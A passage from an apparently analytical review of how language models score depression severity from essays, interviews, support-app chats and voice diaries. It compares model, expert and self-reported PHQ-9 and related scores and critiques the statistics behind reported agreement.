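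Cutting a transcript into segments works best when the interviewer asks about one symptom at a time. *ADAPTS* (Vail, Cicconet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for interviews that mix questions from several scales. The system calls the model separately for each of 15 HAM-D items, and the model searches the entire interview each time, so a remark about sleep during a discussion of anxiety can still count towards the insomnia items. For each item, the model finds the relevant passages, writes a justification that cites them, and then scores how often the symptom occurs and how intense it is.

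Before the model can score an interview, software has to transcribe the recording and work out who is speaking. The system assumes that the clinician is the speaker who opens with questions that match the Hamilton interview. If it mixes up the speakers, it could treat the clinician's question about suicide as the patient's statement.

Vail and colleagues left out the HAM-D's two items on slowness and agitation because a transcript does not show how a patient moves, so their total covers fewer symptoms than the clinician's. Ganesan and colleagues instead require the model to score movement even when the essay contains no evidence of it. Vail and colleagues also tried adding rules from expert clinicians, such as not counting insomnia with a clear outside cause, since a patient kept awake by neighbours' loud music may not be depressed.

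### Extracting features for a regression

A model can also rate many aspects of a text and leave the depression score to a separate formula. Lee, Han and Woo (2026), in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, had Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, answer 23 questions about each DAIC-WOZ interview on a scale from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Extremely"). Each question was a separate call, and the model returned only a number. The questions fell into three groups:

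- Eight asked how much the participant expressed each PHQ-8 symptom.
- Five concerned language, such as how negative it was and how much the participant focused on themselves.
- Ten concerned distorted thinking, such as expecting the worst without evidence or ignoring anything positive.

Lee and colleagues then fitted a linear regression to 140 interviews with known PHQ-8 totals:

predicted PHQ-8 = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₂₃x₂₃

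Here x₁ to x₂₃ are the model's answers, and the regression finds the weights b that bring the predictions closest to the participants' actual totals. With the same weights, the average error was 2.91 points for 46 other people in DAIC-WOZ and 2.86 points for 86 people from E-DAIC, whose scores were not used in the regression.

Replacing the 23 questions with a single one about the severity of the participant's depressive symptoms, and fitting a regression to the answers, raised the errors to 3.51 and 3.87 points. Ten questions on subjects such as politics, music and food gave errors of more than 5 points, so the depression questions were clearly capturing relevant information. But in the DAIC-WOZ test, the eight symptom questions alone gave an error of 2.97 points, almost as low as all 23 together, so the questions about language and thinking added little.

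Not all the features worked. The model's ratings of slowed or restless movement were unrelated to participants' own answers on that item. It rated self-focused language 8 for 137 of the 140 people in the training set, so a regression could learn nothing useful from that feature.

The need for a regression may depend on the condition. In *Reading between the Lines*, Braun, Rüggeberg and colleagues (2026) compared direct ratings with extracted features in interviews with 154 mostly older German speakers who had come for dementia screening. Extracting features reduced the error in rating dementia by up to 35%. For depression, the best direct ratings were already within 0.6 of a stage on average, over a range of five stages. One likely reason is that people can describe their low mood, while signs of dementia often appear in how they speak.

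### Fine-tuning on questionnaire scores

In fine-tuning, researchers give the model many texts with known depression scores and adjust its internal weights to bring its predictions closer to those scores.

Tieleman and colleagues started with Qwen 3.5 27B, an openly available model. They replaced the part that predicts the next token with a layer that outputs a single number, the estimated PHQ-9 total. They trained the model on data from 3,111 Ash users who had filled in the questionnaire.

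Few of those users had low scores. To get more examples, the researchers used another model, Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate totals for users who had not filled in the questionnaire, and added the 521 whose estimate was below 10. They then used their trained model to label 1,892 more users. The final training set of 5,524 users therefore included many scores that models had estimated.

Training a model to minimise squared error tends to pull its predictions towards the average. If a conversation reveals little, the best guess by that measure is the average score of people with similar conversations. Users' average total was about 16. Among 422 test users, the model placed only 1 of the 29 with minimal depression and 51 of the 127 with severe depression in the correct band.

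Researchers can also fine-tune a model on clinicians' ratings. *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation* describes a smaller German model trained on MADRS item scores from real and artificial interviews. Fine-tuning reduced its errors by 75% compared with the version that wasn't fine-tuned. That figure probably overstates the benefit of fine-tuning, because a model of this type isn't built to follow an instruction to rate someone.

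Fine-tuning can lower a model's sensitivity, the share of people with depression it correctly identifies. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* describes a study of app users' diaries in which a fine-tuned model correctly identified 95.5% of people without depression. According to Tieleman and colleagues, its sensitivity was only 62%. Without fine-tuning, sensitivity reached 93%.

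### Built-in agreement

These methods differ in whether the researchers built the score using the same questionnaire they tested it against. Lee and colleagues chose their regression weights to match the PHQ-8, and Tieleman and colleagues trained their model to match the PHQ-9. Ganesan and colleagues did not fit GPT-4 to their participants' answers, so its scores could easily have disagreed with those answers. Their correlation of 0.70 is therefore better evidence of validity than the same correlation from a model trained on the PHQ-9.

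Researchers have to test a trained score on new people because fitting guarantees some agreement with the people it was trained on. Least-squares regression finds the weights that give the highest possible correlation with the questionnaire or clinician rating for those people. With 23 features of random noise and 140 people, that correlation would typically still be about 0.4 (the square root of 23/139).

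A score that accurately predicts questionnaire results for new people does not necessarily measure depression. Suppose people who mention unemployment tend to have higher PHQ-9 totals. Training will raise the score of anyone who mentions unemployment, whether or not they are depressed. That can improve agreement with the questionnaire in this population while making the score a worse measure of depression. This problem matters less if the goal is only to estimate missing PHQ-9 totals for similar people.

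Fitting even just the thresholds for severity labels can change which method looks best. Chen marked the symptoms in each Reddit post, then converted the count into a severity label using thresholds either fixed in advance or fitted to 600 labelled posts. In one of the two collections, fitting raised the weighted kappa by 0.10 to 0.17. Counting symptoms agreed better with the human labels than asking each model to reason and choose a label itself when the thresholds were fitted, but less well when they were fixed, although several of these differences could be due to chance.

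Rescaling a single prompted score against known scores to remove its offset leaves the correlation unchanged, but using known scores to choose the weights for 23 features can raise it, because the weights change how the combined score ranks people.

Prompted scores also depend partly on the questionnaire. The prompt often contains the questionnaire's items, and some prompts include examples with known scores. Researchers can also try many prompts and report the one whose scores agree best with the criterion, which amounts to fitting the scores by hand. Lin guarded against this by finalizing the main analysis code before comparing any scores with the PHQ-8.

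## The same essays scored by models, experts and their writers

A correlation between a model's scores and the PHQ-9 is easier to interpret if human raters have scored the same texts. Ganesan and colleagues used essays that GPT-4, two psychology experts and the writers all rated on the nine PHQ-9 symptoms. GPT-4 agreed with the writers about as well as the experts did. It agreed more closely with the experts than with the writers, but the reason is harder to establish.

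### Who wrote the essays and who rated them

Gu, Kjell and colleagues (2025) collected the essays in an online survey in August 2020, which they describe in *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*. They recruited 258 people who reported a diagnosis of major depression, 259 who reported one of generalised anxiety disorder, and 491 without screening. After they excluded inattentive participants and those with no saved data, 963 remained, about 70% of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Ganesan and colleagues analysed 955 of the 963.

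The essay instructions asked whether participants had been depressed, told them to write about whatever was most important to them, and listed no symptoms. Participants also described their depression in single words and short phrases, and answered the same kinds of question about worry. They filled in the PHQ-9 and three other questionnaires afterwards, so its wording could not influence the essays. However, the whole survey took a median of 20 minutes, and the essay question resembles the PHQ-9, which may raise agreement.

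Participants' PHQ-9 scores also varied widely, which makes high correlations more likely. Their totals averaged 11.6 with a standard deviation of 7.6 points, compared with 6.6 in Palmer and colleagues' patients. If GPT-4's scores had the same relation to the PHQ-9 in a group with a standard deviation of only 5 points, a correlation of 0.70 would fall to about 0.54.

The experts independently rated 209 of the essays, chosen at random, using almost the same steps as GPT-4. They scored the stated symptoms first and then estimated the rest. The experts and GPT-4 therefore read the same essays and used a similar method to estimate symptoms the essays didn't mention.

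Both experts are co-authors of the paper, and one co-founded a company that uses language analysis to diagnose mental health problems. They also had only a paragraph to judge from, so their ratings are not equivalent to a clinical assessment.

### Agreement on the total score

These are the correlations between PHQ-9 totals for the 209 essays:

| Raters compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The two experts | 0.83 |
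| GPT-4 and the experts (average) | 0.81 |
| GPT-4 and the writers | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 and the writers | 0.68 |
| The experts (average) and the writers | 0.68 |

GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.80 with one expert's and 0.81 with the other's. In ranking these essays by severity, its scores therefore agreed with each expert's almost as closely as the two experts' scores agreed with each other.

The table does not show that GPT-4 was better than the experts at predicting what the writers would report. With 209 essays, chance can shift a correlation of this size by about 0.07 in either direction. The experts' 0.68 is also an average of two separate correlations. Averaging the two experts' scores for each essay would cancel some of their individual errors. If their scores were equally spread out, the averaged scores would correlate with the writers' totals at about:

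(0.68 + 0.68) / √(2 + 2 × 0.83) = 0.71

The subsample seems to have been typical. The first version of the paper reports a correlation of 0.71 between GPT-4's scores and the writers' self-reports across all 955 essays.

GPT-5, a later and more capable OpenAI model, did no better than GPT-4. RoBERTa-large, a much older and smaller model, did about as well. Gu and colleagues used it to turn each essay into a list of numbers, then trained a regression to predict PHQ-9 totals from those numbers. On essays held back from training, the predictions correlated at 0.69 with the writers' totals.

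Scores from two experts, two large models and a small trained model all had correlations near 0.70 with self-report. The essays probably limit the agreement because they leave out much of what people report on the questionnaire. Adding another reader would not help much, since the correlations in the table imply that the best weighted combination of GPT-4's score and one expert's would correlate at only about 0.73 with self-report. More information from the writers helped more, with the correlation rising to 0.78 when Gu and colleagues trained a model on everything participants had written or selected about both depression and worry.

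### Agreement on each symptom

Agreement varied much more between symptoms than between raters. In this table, each figure involving the experts is an average over the two of them:

| Symptom | GPT-4 and experts | GPT-4 and writers | Experts and writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Loss of interest | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Fatigue | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Sleep | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
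| Worthlessness or guilt | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Poor concentration | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Appetite | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Slowed or restless movement | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

The experts also did poorly on most of the symptoms that GPT-4 judged poorly. In an earlier study, *Freely Generated Word Responses Analyzed With Artificial Intelligence Predict Self-Reported Symptoms*, Kjell, Johnsson and Sikström (2021) found a similar pattern with a different method. They asked 411 people the same question but had them answer in five single words, then analysed the words with a technique that records which words tend to occur together and ignores word order. The resulting scores correlated at 0.60 with the PHQ-9 item on feeling down, 0.38 with the item on suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and 0.30 with the item on movement.

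Much of the variation therefore probably comes from the question. People asked whether they are depressed write about their mood. They may not see their appetite or concentration as relevant, even if they would report problems with both on a questionnaire.

The PHQ-9 item on movement covers slowness or restlessness that other people could have noticed, which a writer may not be well placed to judge. It also gives the same score for either, though they are opposite changes. GPT-4 and the experts agreed poorly even with each other on this item, so they had no common idea of what counts as evidence for it.

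The pattern was different for suicidal thoughts, where GPT-4 and the experts agreed fairly well with each other (0.63) but poorly with the writers (0.31 and 0.30). Both could recognise the same few essays that mentioned suicidal thoughts, but not the people who reported them on the questionnaire and left them out of the essay.

A good correlation for total scores can hide errors on individual symptoms. Depressive symptoms tend to occur together, so a rater who judged only how distressed someone seemed and gave every symptom a similar score could still rank people's totals quite well. *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic* reports a similar contrast for a 21-item version of the HAM-D, scored from transcripts of interviews with people playing patients. ChatGPT's totals showed excellent agreement, but human experts did better on individual items, and ChatGPT repeatedly overrated insomnia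 and bodily symptoms.

The order of the items also depends on the statistic used. *Leveraging large language models for automated depression screening* reports how often models matched people's exact answers on the PHQ-8. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, matched 72% of answers about movement and 49% of answers about depressed mood, which reverses the order in the table above. This is probably because most people answer "not at all" to the movement item, so a model that usually gives 0 will usually be right. Giving everyone a 0 would not produce a high correlation, because correlation measures whether the model gives higher scores to people who scored themselves higher.

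### Stated and inferred symptoms

Because GPT-4 had to separate the symptoms it found in the essay from those it estimated, Ganesan and colleagues could check the two kinds of score separately. They did the same for GPT-5. The correlations below are with self-report, for all 955 essays:

| Symptom | GPT-4: essays stating it | GPT-4: stated | GPT-4: inferred | GPT-5: essays stating it | GPT-5: stated | GPT-5: inferred |
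|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood | 96% | 0.70 | 0.44 | 89% | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Loss of interest | 54% | 0.71 | 0.43 | 41% | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Fatigue | 25% | 0.58 | 0.51 | 17% | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Worthlessness or guilt | 24% | 0.57 | 0.45 | 20% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Sleep | 11% | 0.52 | 0.43 | 12% | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Poor concentration | 9% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 12% | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 6% | 0.75 | 0.21 | 13% | 0.70 | 0.05 |
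| Appetite | 5% | 0.47 | 0.33 | 6% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Slowed or restless movement | 3% | 0.33 | 0.24 | 5% | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Mean | 26% | 0.57 | 0.39 | 24% | 0.56 | 0.30 |

"Stating" a symptom must include denying it. Otherwise, depressed mood could hardly reach 96%, since many participants were not depressed and the instructions told them to write about not being depressed.

For GPT-4, the mean correlation was 0.57 for stated symptoms and 0.39 for inferred ones. A model can infer a lot about unmentioned symptoms from the general tone of a text. Someone who sounds miserable is more likely than average to be sleeping badly, so a model can guess at sleep even when the text doesn't mention it. In the five-word study, a score based only on the words' pleasantness had a correlation of 0.57, in absolute value, with the PHQ-9 total, compared with 0.60 for the score that Kjell and colleagues had trained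 on the questionnaire itself.

Suicidal thoughts are much harder to guess. GPT-4's scores correlated with self-report at 0.75 in the 53 or so essays that raised the subject and at 0.21 in the other 94% or so. Part of this gap may be statistical. Essays that raise suicide probably include both firm denials and serious thoughts, while most people who don't mention it would answer 0, and a narrow range of answers lowers a correlation. Even so, the scores were a poor guide to who would report suicidal thoughts when the essay didn't mention suicide, which limits their use for finding people at risk.

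GPT-5 found statements about suicidal thoughts in more than twice as many essays as GPT-4 did, and its scores for those essays were almost as accurate as GPT-4's. For essays where it found no such statement, its scores had a correlation of only 0.05 with self-report. Its inferences were also weaker than GPT-4's for all other symptoms except depressed mood and loss of interest. These weaker inferences may explain why its total score agreed with self-report no better than GPT-4's did.

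The figures for movement are too uncertain to interpret in detail. GPT-4 found a statement about it in only about 32 essays, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.6, although the measured value was 0.33.

### The missing top scores

GPT-4 gave a score of 0 about as often as the writers did, but it rarely gave a 3. For most symptoms its most common score was 1. Ganesan and colleagues describe this as a bias towards underestimating severity.

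The prompt defined a 3 as high severity instead of near-daily occurrence, which may have contributed. But people seldom mention frequency when they describe their mood in a paragraph, so a cautious rater would tend to choose 1 or 2 under either definition.

Suppose someone has four symptoms nearly every day and no others. Her PHQ-9 total is 12, above the usual cut-off of 10. A rater who detects all four but scores each of them 2 instead of 3 gives her 8, below the cut-off. If the rater lowered everyone's scores in the same proportion, the correlation would not reveal the problem, just as it would not reveal an offset.

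### How GPT-4 connects the symptoms

Ganesan and colleagues also tested whether depressive symptoms go together in GPT-4's scores as they do in the writers' own answers. They calculated the correlation between each pair of symptoms in both sets. The correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.78 for GPT-4 and from 0.38 to 0.78 for self-report, and the two patterns were similar for seven of the nine symptoms.

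The exceptions were movement and suicidal thoughts. Movement was more closely tied to the other symptoms in GPT-4's scores than in self-report, and suicidal thoughts were less closely tied to them. Both differences probably result from how GPT-4 scores symptoms that an essay doesn't mention. It inferred movement in about 97% of essays, and a score inferred from the other symptoms will correlate with them. But when an essay didn't mention suicide, GPT-4's score for it depended only weakly on depressed mood and loss of interest.

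A regression of the inferred scores on the stated ones shows which symptoms GPT-4 used as evidence for others. Larger weights mean that an inferred score rose more steeply with the stated one:

- Depressed mood and loss of interest influenced nearly every other symptom. The weight of depressed mood on inferred loss of interest was 0.49.
- Sleep problems raised the inferred scores for appetite (0.24) and fatigue (0.18), but fatigue and appetite had no clear effect on inferred sleep.
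- Almost any stated symptom raised inferred fatigue, while stated fatigue had little effect on anything else.

The largest weight, 0.60 for the effect of loss of interest on inferred depressed mood, comes from very few cases, because only about 34 essays did not mention depressed mood.

Ganesan and colleagues treat the correlations among GPT-4's nine scores as evidence of reliability, but this evidence is weaker than it would be for a questionnaire, where each item gets a separate response and the answers could disagree. GPT-4 produced all nine scores from one paragraph and derived most of them partly from the others, so the scores would look consistent even if the inferences were wrong.

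GPT-4 agreed more closely with self-report on the order in which symptoms appear as depression becomes more severe. Some symptoms, such as fatigue, appear even in mild depression, while others appear mainly in severe depression. Ganesan and colleagues used a statistical model to put the nine symptoms in this order, once from GPT-4's scores and once from self-report. No symptom's position differed by more than one place. Both orders began with fatigue, depressed mood and loss of interest and ended with suicidal thoughts. GPT-5's order was further off, with sleep, fatigue and appetite each two places later than in self-report.

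GPT-4 seems to have based its scores on the passages it quoted as evidence. Of 25 words and short phrases typical of those passages, 12 correlated significantly with its total scores. Among words typical of the rest of the essays, only "it" did, and that correlation was negligible (0.09). This check would miss evidence that depends on whole sentences, but it showed no sign that GPT-4 relied on hidden cues in the wording.

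### What GPT-4 and the experts share beyond self-report

GPT-4 agreed better with the experts than with the people whose depression it was rating. Suppose we look only at writers with the same PHQ-9 total. Would GPT-4 still give higher scores to the ones whom the experts rated higher? A partial correlation answers this by removing from both sets of scores whatever a straight line can predict from self-report:

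partial r = (r_GE − r_GS × r_ES) / √((1 − r_GS²) × (1 − r_ES²))

Here G stands for GPT-4, E for the experts and S for self-report. The calculation has three steps:

1. If GPT-4 and the experts had nothing in common except their link with self-report, they would correlate at 0.70 × 0.68, or about 0.48.
2. They actually correlate at 0.81, which is 0.33 higher.
3. Dividing by √((1 − 0.70²) × (1 − 0.68²)), or 0.52, puts this excess back on the scale of a correlation and gives about 0.64.

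The result is approximate because the figures for the experts are averages, but it is still high. The same calculation for the two experts gives 0.68, so after accounting for self-report, GPT-4 agreed with an expert almost as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

Random error in the PHQ-9 explains only a little of this. If people sometimes tick the wrong box, controlling for their totals does not fully control for their depression. When 122 people in a later sample repeated the PHQ-9 after two weeks, Gu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the two sets of scores. Using that figure as the questionnaire's reliability lowers the partial correlation from 0.64 to about 0.57.

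### Insight or a shared source

One explanation is that GPT-4 and the experts noticed something real that the questionnaire missed. People can misjudge their own condition, and a reader may see hopelessness in an essay by someone who ticks "several days". *DepressLLM* (2025) describes a model that detects depression from people's accounts of their lives. Two psychiatrists reviewed cases where the model and the PHQ-9 disagreed, and they often sided with the model. The model predicted 0 for two people whose PHQ-9 totals were 5 and 6. Both psychiatrists considered these people normal and suspected that symptoms unrelated to mood had raised their totals. In another case, they thought a participant's resigned attitude ("Isn't everyone like this?") might have led to underreporting on the questionnaire.

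The psychiatrists did not always approve of the model's answers. One thought it had treated past symptoms as current and missed signs of resilience. More importantly, they were judging the same accounts given to the model and commenting on its answers, so their support for it is open to the same doubt as the experts' agreement with GPT-4.

The other explanation is that everyone who reads an essay depends on what the writer chose to include. Suppose two people both score 14 on the PHQ-9. One writes about crying every evening, and the other writes mostly about a busy job and mentions feeling a bit flat. GPT-4 and the experts would all rate the first person as more depressed. They would agree with one another and differ from the questionnaire, but they might only have detected that the first person writes more openly.

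Research on how people judge one another gives some support to both sides. Bjornsdottir and colleagues (2021) note in *Consensus enables accurate social judgments* that agreement between judges is necessary for accuracy but does not guarantee it, though they expect judges to agree more often on valid cues. The psychologist David Kenny's model of how observers come to agree about someone's personality predicts that having seen the same behaviour contributes relatively little. But in the same model, observers who have never met the person agree only because they share stereotypes. GPT-4 and the experts were in nearly the same position, and they may also share assumptions about how depressed people write. Connelly and Ones (2010) combined 263 samples of personality ratings and found that observers become substantially more accurate only when they know the person intimately.

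In Ganesan and colleagues' results, suicidal thoughts provide the best evidence that GPT-4 and the experts agree because they read the same essays. Their agreement on this symptom falls only from 0.63 to about 0.59 when self-report is held constant. This is hard to attribute to insight, because people generally know whether they have had such thoughts, and a reader has almost nothing to go on when an essay doesn't mention them. Some people may admit in an essay what they deny on a form, but only about 6% of essays raise the subject, so the simpler explanation is that writers left these thoughts out.

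Gu and colleagues' follow-up suggests that a person's score depends considerably on what a particular essay says. The same 122 people answered the essay question again after two weeks. The small trained model's scores for the two essays correlated at 0.66, compared with 0.85 for the PHQ-9 over the same period. Real changes in mood would lower both figures, so the model's lower correlation probably comes from differences in what people wrote and how the model scored it. The two experts, reading the same essay, had agreed at 0.83. The comparison is rough because the raters and samples differ, but it suggests that a new essay can change a person's score more than a new reader does.

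If essays did reveal depression that the questionnaire misses, scores based on them should predict its consequences better than the PHQ-9 does. Gu and colleagues had data on this from 145 people, who reported how much sick leave they had taken and how many healthcare visits they had made because of their mental health:

| Outcome | Essay score trained on the PHQ-9 | PHQ-9 itself |
|---|---|---|
| Sick leave, last three months | 0.24 | 0.29 |
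| Sick leave, last year | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Healthcare visits, last year | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The essay scores did no better than the questionnaire, but this is a weak test of the insight explanation. Gu and colleagues had trained the model to reproduce PHQ-9 totals, which makes it less likely to pick up anything the PHQ-9 misses. GPT-4 had no such training, so its scores would be a fairer test.

A more direct test would have each person write two essays on different days, with GPT-4 scoring one and the experts scoring the other. Agreement that depends on what someone happened to write that day should disappear, while agreement based on the person's depression should mostly remain. The scores could still agree partly because some people write more openly than others on both days. To rule that out, the experts would have to interview the writers and ask about symptoms the essays left out.

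## Agreement with self-report across different kinds of text

GPT-4 and the two experts rated essays that answered a direct question about depression, and GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.70 with the PHQ-9. Most of what people write or say is about other things, and for posts, messages, diaries, interviews and chats, correlations with questionnaires range from about 0.3 to 0.7. The choice of model explains only part of the variation.

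### Posts, messages and the first interviews

The lowest correlations come from social media and text messages, in earlier studies whose results Tieleman and colleagues collected to compare with their own. Liu and colleagues (2023) studied 120 people and found correlations with the PHQ-9 of 0.36 for Facebook posts and 0.29 for text messages. Rai and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.39 for Facebook posts, which leaves about 85% of the variation in PHQ-9 totals unexplained.

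Rai and colleagues' figure also applies only to White users. When they tested the same model on Black users, the correlation was 0.13. The Donders Institute's *The language of depression isn't universal* reports that researchers linked five themes in White users' posts, including worthlessness and despair, to depression. None of the five tracked severity in Black users, and the researchers found no other themes that did. A correlation for a mixed sample can therefore hide a group whose scores barely agree with self-report.

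Text from treatment has given somewhat higher correlations. Tieleman and colleagues cite 0.45 for psychotherapy transcripts from 124 patients (Lalk and colleagues, 2024) and 0.61 for clinical notes on 48,594 patients (Alves and colleagues, 2025).

Much of the research on interviews relies on DAIC-WOZ, the 189 conversations with the animated interviewer Ellie. Participants filled in the PHQ-8, and 57 of the 189 scored 10 or more. Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) reviewed 129 results in *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, and 73 used DAIC-WOZ or a dataset derived from it. These 73 results are far from independent because they largely concern the same people. Tieleman and colleagues cite a finding that many models trained on DAIC-WOZ get their accuracy from Ellie's scripted prompts and not from what participants say.

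Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2023), in *The Capability of Large Language Models to Measure Psychiatric Functioning*, avoided that problem by removing Ellie's side of the conversation. They gave the participants' words to Med-PaLM 2, a Google model with extra training on medical text but none on depression scores. They asked the model whether it was familiar with the PHQ-8, then asked it to estimate each participant's score. Across 145 interviews, the estimates correlated at 0.55 with the participants' self-reported PHQ-8 scores.

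Galatzer-Levy and colleagues concluded that the model's PHQ-8 scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of human clinical raters, but the PHQ-8 is a self-report questionnaire, so the "raters" were the participants themselves. The test also compared only the average scores, 8.5 for the model and 7.9 for the participants, and averages can be the same even when the two scores differ for almost every participant.

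The paper's error figures are also inconsistent. The standard deviation was 9.0 points for the model's scores and 5.4 for the participants'. With a correlation of 0.55, the typical error would be about 7.5 points, or 4.5 after the best possible rescaling, but the paper reports 3.9. At least one of the published numbers must be wrong or come from a different calculation, so the 0.55 is best treated as approximate.

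### Conversations with a support app

People use support apps to talk about how they feel, so their messages should reveal more than Facebook posts do. Tieleman and colleagues predicted PHQ-9 scores from users' first week of conversation with the chatbot Ash, a median of 80 messages. The users had filled in the questionnaire before they started. For 422 users kept out of training, the predictions correlated at 0.67 with the questionnaire scores and were off by 4.0 points on average. Predicting the average score for everyone would have given an average error of about 5.1 points, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

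At the usual cut-off of 10, the AUC was 0.88. The model flagged 92% of the users who scored 10 or more and cleared 64% of those who scored less. Because most Ash users are depressed, a third of the people it cleared had scored 10 or more.

An earlier version of the paper reported much better results, with a correlation of 0.80 and an average error of 2.6 points in 842 held-out users. The current version, from November 2026, replaces these figures without explaining the change. It splits 842 held-out users into 420 for choosing the best saved stage of training and 422 for the final test. If the researchers had previously used all 842 for both purposes, the earlier results would have been somewhat too good, though probably not by this much. They had also trained the earlier model differently. Anyone who cites the study should use the current figures.

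The test used only real questionnaire answers, so the scores that models estimated for the training set could not directly inflate the result. These estimates also made little difference to the correlation. A model trained only on real PHQ-9 totals reached 0.64. Adding Claude Opus's estimates gave 0.63, and adding estimates from the researchers' own models gave 0.66. Averaging this model's predictions with those of a second one, which gave more weight to the rarer severity bands, produced the final 0.67. The estimates mainly helped with people at the ends of the scale, reducing the average error from 4.7 to 4.3 points when all five severity bands counted equally.

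Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash and the study, would benefit from a score that tracks its users' depression without a questionnaire. It published the lower figures too, but nobody outside the company has yet repeated the test on another app's users.

Tieleman and colleagues suspect that careless questionnaire answers cause some of the remaining error. They gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the conversations and PHQ-9 answers of 750 users and asked whether the two were consistent. It classified the conversation as contradicting the questionnaire for 10% of users overall and for 33% of those with minimal depression. Some of those users may well have answered carelessly, since a quarter of them answered 0 to every item. But people with few symptoms also answer 0, and they may still use an app like Ash to talk about their problems. A model that reads only the conversation could easily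 overestimate their depression.

### Life memories and voice diaries

Some researchers ask people about their lives without mentioning depression. For *DepressLLM*, 3,699 people in South Korea recalled one joyful and one painful memory. The researchers fine-tuned several models on 80% of the transcripts and tested them on the other 740 people. They don't report a correlation coefficient, but the best version based on GPT-4.1 had an AUC of 0.84 at a PHQ-9 cut-off of 10.

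The model gives a probability for every possible PHQ-9 total, and the researchers add up the probabilities of all totals at or above the cut-off. They then calculate how confident the model is:

confidence = 2 × |probability of depression − 0.5|

Probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 both give a confidence of 0.96. When the cut-off was 5, the model made 16 predictions that had a confidence of at least 0.95 but disagreed with the questionnaire. The two psychiatrists reviewed these cases. Both agreed with the model in 12, and they disagreed with each other about the other 4.

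There are reasons to be cautious about treating this as support for the model over the questionnaire. Both psychiatrists co-wrote the paper. They reviewed only the errors in which the model was most confident, out of roughly 200 errors among the 740 people at this cut-off. In 10 of the 12 cases, the model had predicted depression in someone with a PHQ-9 total below 5. For four of these ten people, the psychiatrists commented that the account left the person's current mood unclear, but they accepted the prediction because of risk factors such as a difficult childhood. The PHQ-9 covers the last two weeks, so someone with a difficult childhood and no current symptoms should get a low total.

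In *Scalable depression monitoring with smartphone speech using a multimodal benchmark*, Emden, Richter and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,151 voice diaries from 284 German-speaking adults, 128 of whom had a current or past diagnosis of major depression. Once a week, an app asked participants to talk for one to three minutes about how they had felt in the last week. Software transcribed the recordings, language models turned each transcript into a list of numbers, and a regression used the numbers to predict the person's total on the Beck Depression Inventory.

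The best combination of two language models explained 41% of the variance in total Beck scores (a correlation of about 0.64), while the best model that used only the sound of the voice explained 6%. At least with these methods, people's words predicted their scores far better than the sound of their voices did.

Emden and colleagues also tested whether a model could follow one person over time. They trained a separate model for each person with at least ten diaries to predict the change from one Beck total to the next. These models were hardly better than chance at detecting a worsening of 3 or 5 points, and only modestly better at detecting one of 7 points. Scores that rank people fairly well can therefore still fail to show when one of them is getting worse. Tieleman and colleagues present their model as a monitoring tool but tested it on only one PHQ-9 total per user.

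### The results side by side

This table also includes the essay results from Gu and colleagues and from Ganesan and colleagues. "Trained" means researchers fitted the model to depression scores, and "prompted" means they only gave it instructions.

| Text | People | Model | Trained or prompted | Criterion | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 120 | Earlier language model or word-based method | Trained | PHQ-9 | 0.29 | Liu and colleagues |
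| Facebook posts | 120 | Same | Trained | PHQ-9 | 0.36 | Liu and colleagues |
| Facebook posts, White users | 868 in the whole study | Same | Trained | PHQ-9 | 0.39 | Rai and colleagues |
| Psychotherapy transcripts | 124 | Topic model | Trained | Symptom severity | 0.45 | Lalk and colleagues |
| Weekly voice diaries, patients only | 128 | Multilingual-E5 | Trained | Beck | about 0.45 | Emden and colleagues |
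| DAIC-WOZ interviews | 145 | Med-PaLM 2 | Prompted | PHQ-8 | 0.55 | Galatzer-Levy and colleagues |
| Clinical notes | 48,594 | Machine-learning model | Trained | PHQ-9 | 0.61 | Alves and colleagues |
| Weekly voice diaries, everyone | 284 | Multilingual-E5 and Qwen3-8B | Trained | Beck | about 0.64 | Emden and colleagues |
| Support-app conversations | 422 in the test | Qwen 3.5 27B | Trained | PHQ-9 | 0.67 | Tieleman and colleagues |
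| Essays about depression | 963 | RoBERTa-large | Trained | PHQ-9 | 0.69 | Gu and colleagues |
| Essays about depression | 209 | GPT-4 | Prompted | PHQ-9 | 0.70 | Ganesan and colleagues |

Gu and colleagues' 0.78, from everything their participants wrote or selected, is higher than any figure in the table.

### Pooled estimates

Two meta-analyses have averaged results like these, but both relied mostly on yes-or-no classifications because few studies report correlations with a severity score.

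Fisher and colleagues counted each dataset once, so the many studies of DAIC-WOZ do not dominate their averages. Across 43 studies, models classified 80% of people correctly. The average AUC, from 14 studies, was 0.79. Accuracy varied with the source of the text:

| Source of the text | Studies | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured clinical interviews | 18 | 84% | 81–88% |
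| Text messages and chat logs | 5 | 79% | 66–88% |
| Answers to open-ended questions | 18 | 75% | 68–81% |
| Conversations with a therapist | 2 | 70% | 50–84% |

When Fisher and colleagues tested possible explanations one at a time, only the source of the text significantly predicted accuracy, explaining about 14% of the variance between studies. They excluded studies based only on social media, partly because annotators often decide who is depressed by reading the same posts the model classifies.

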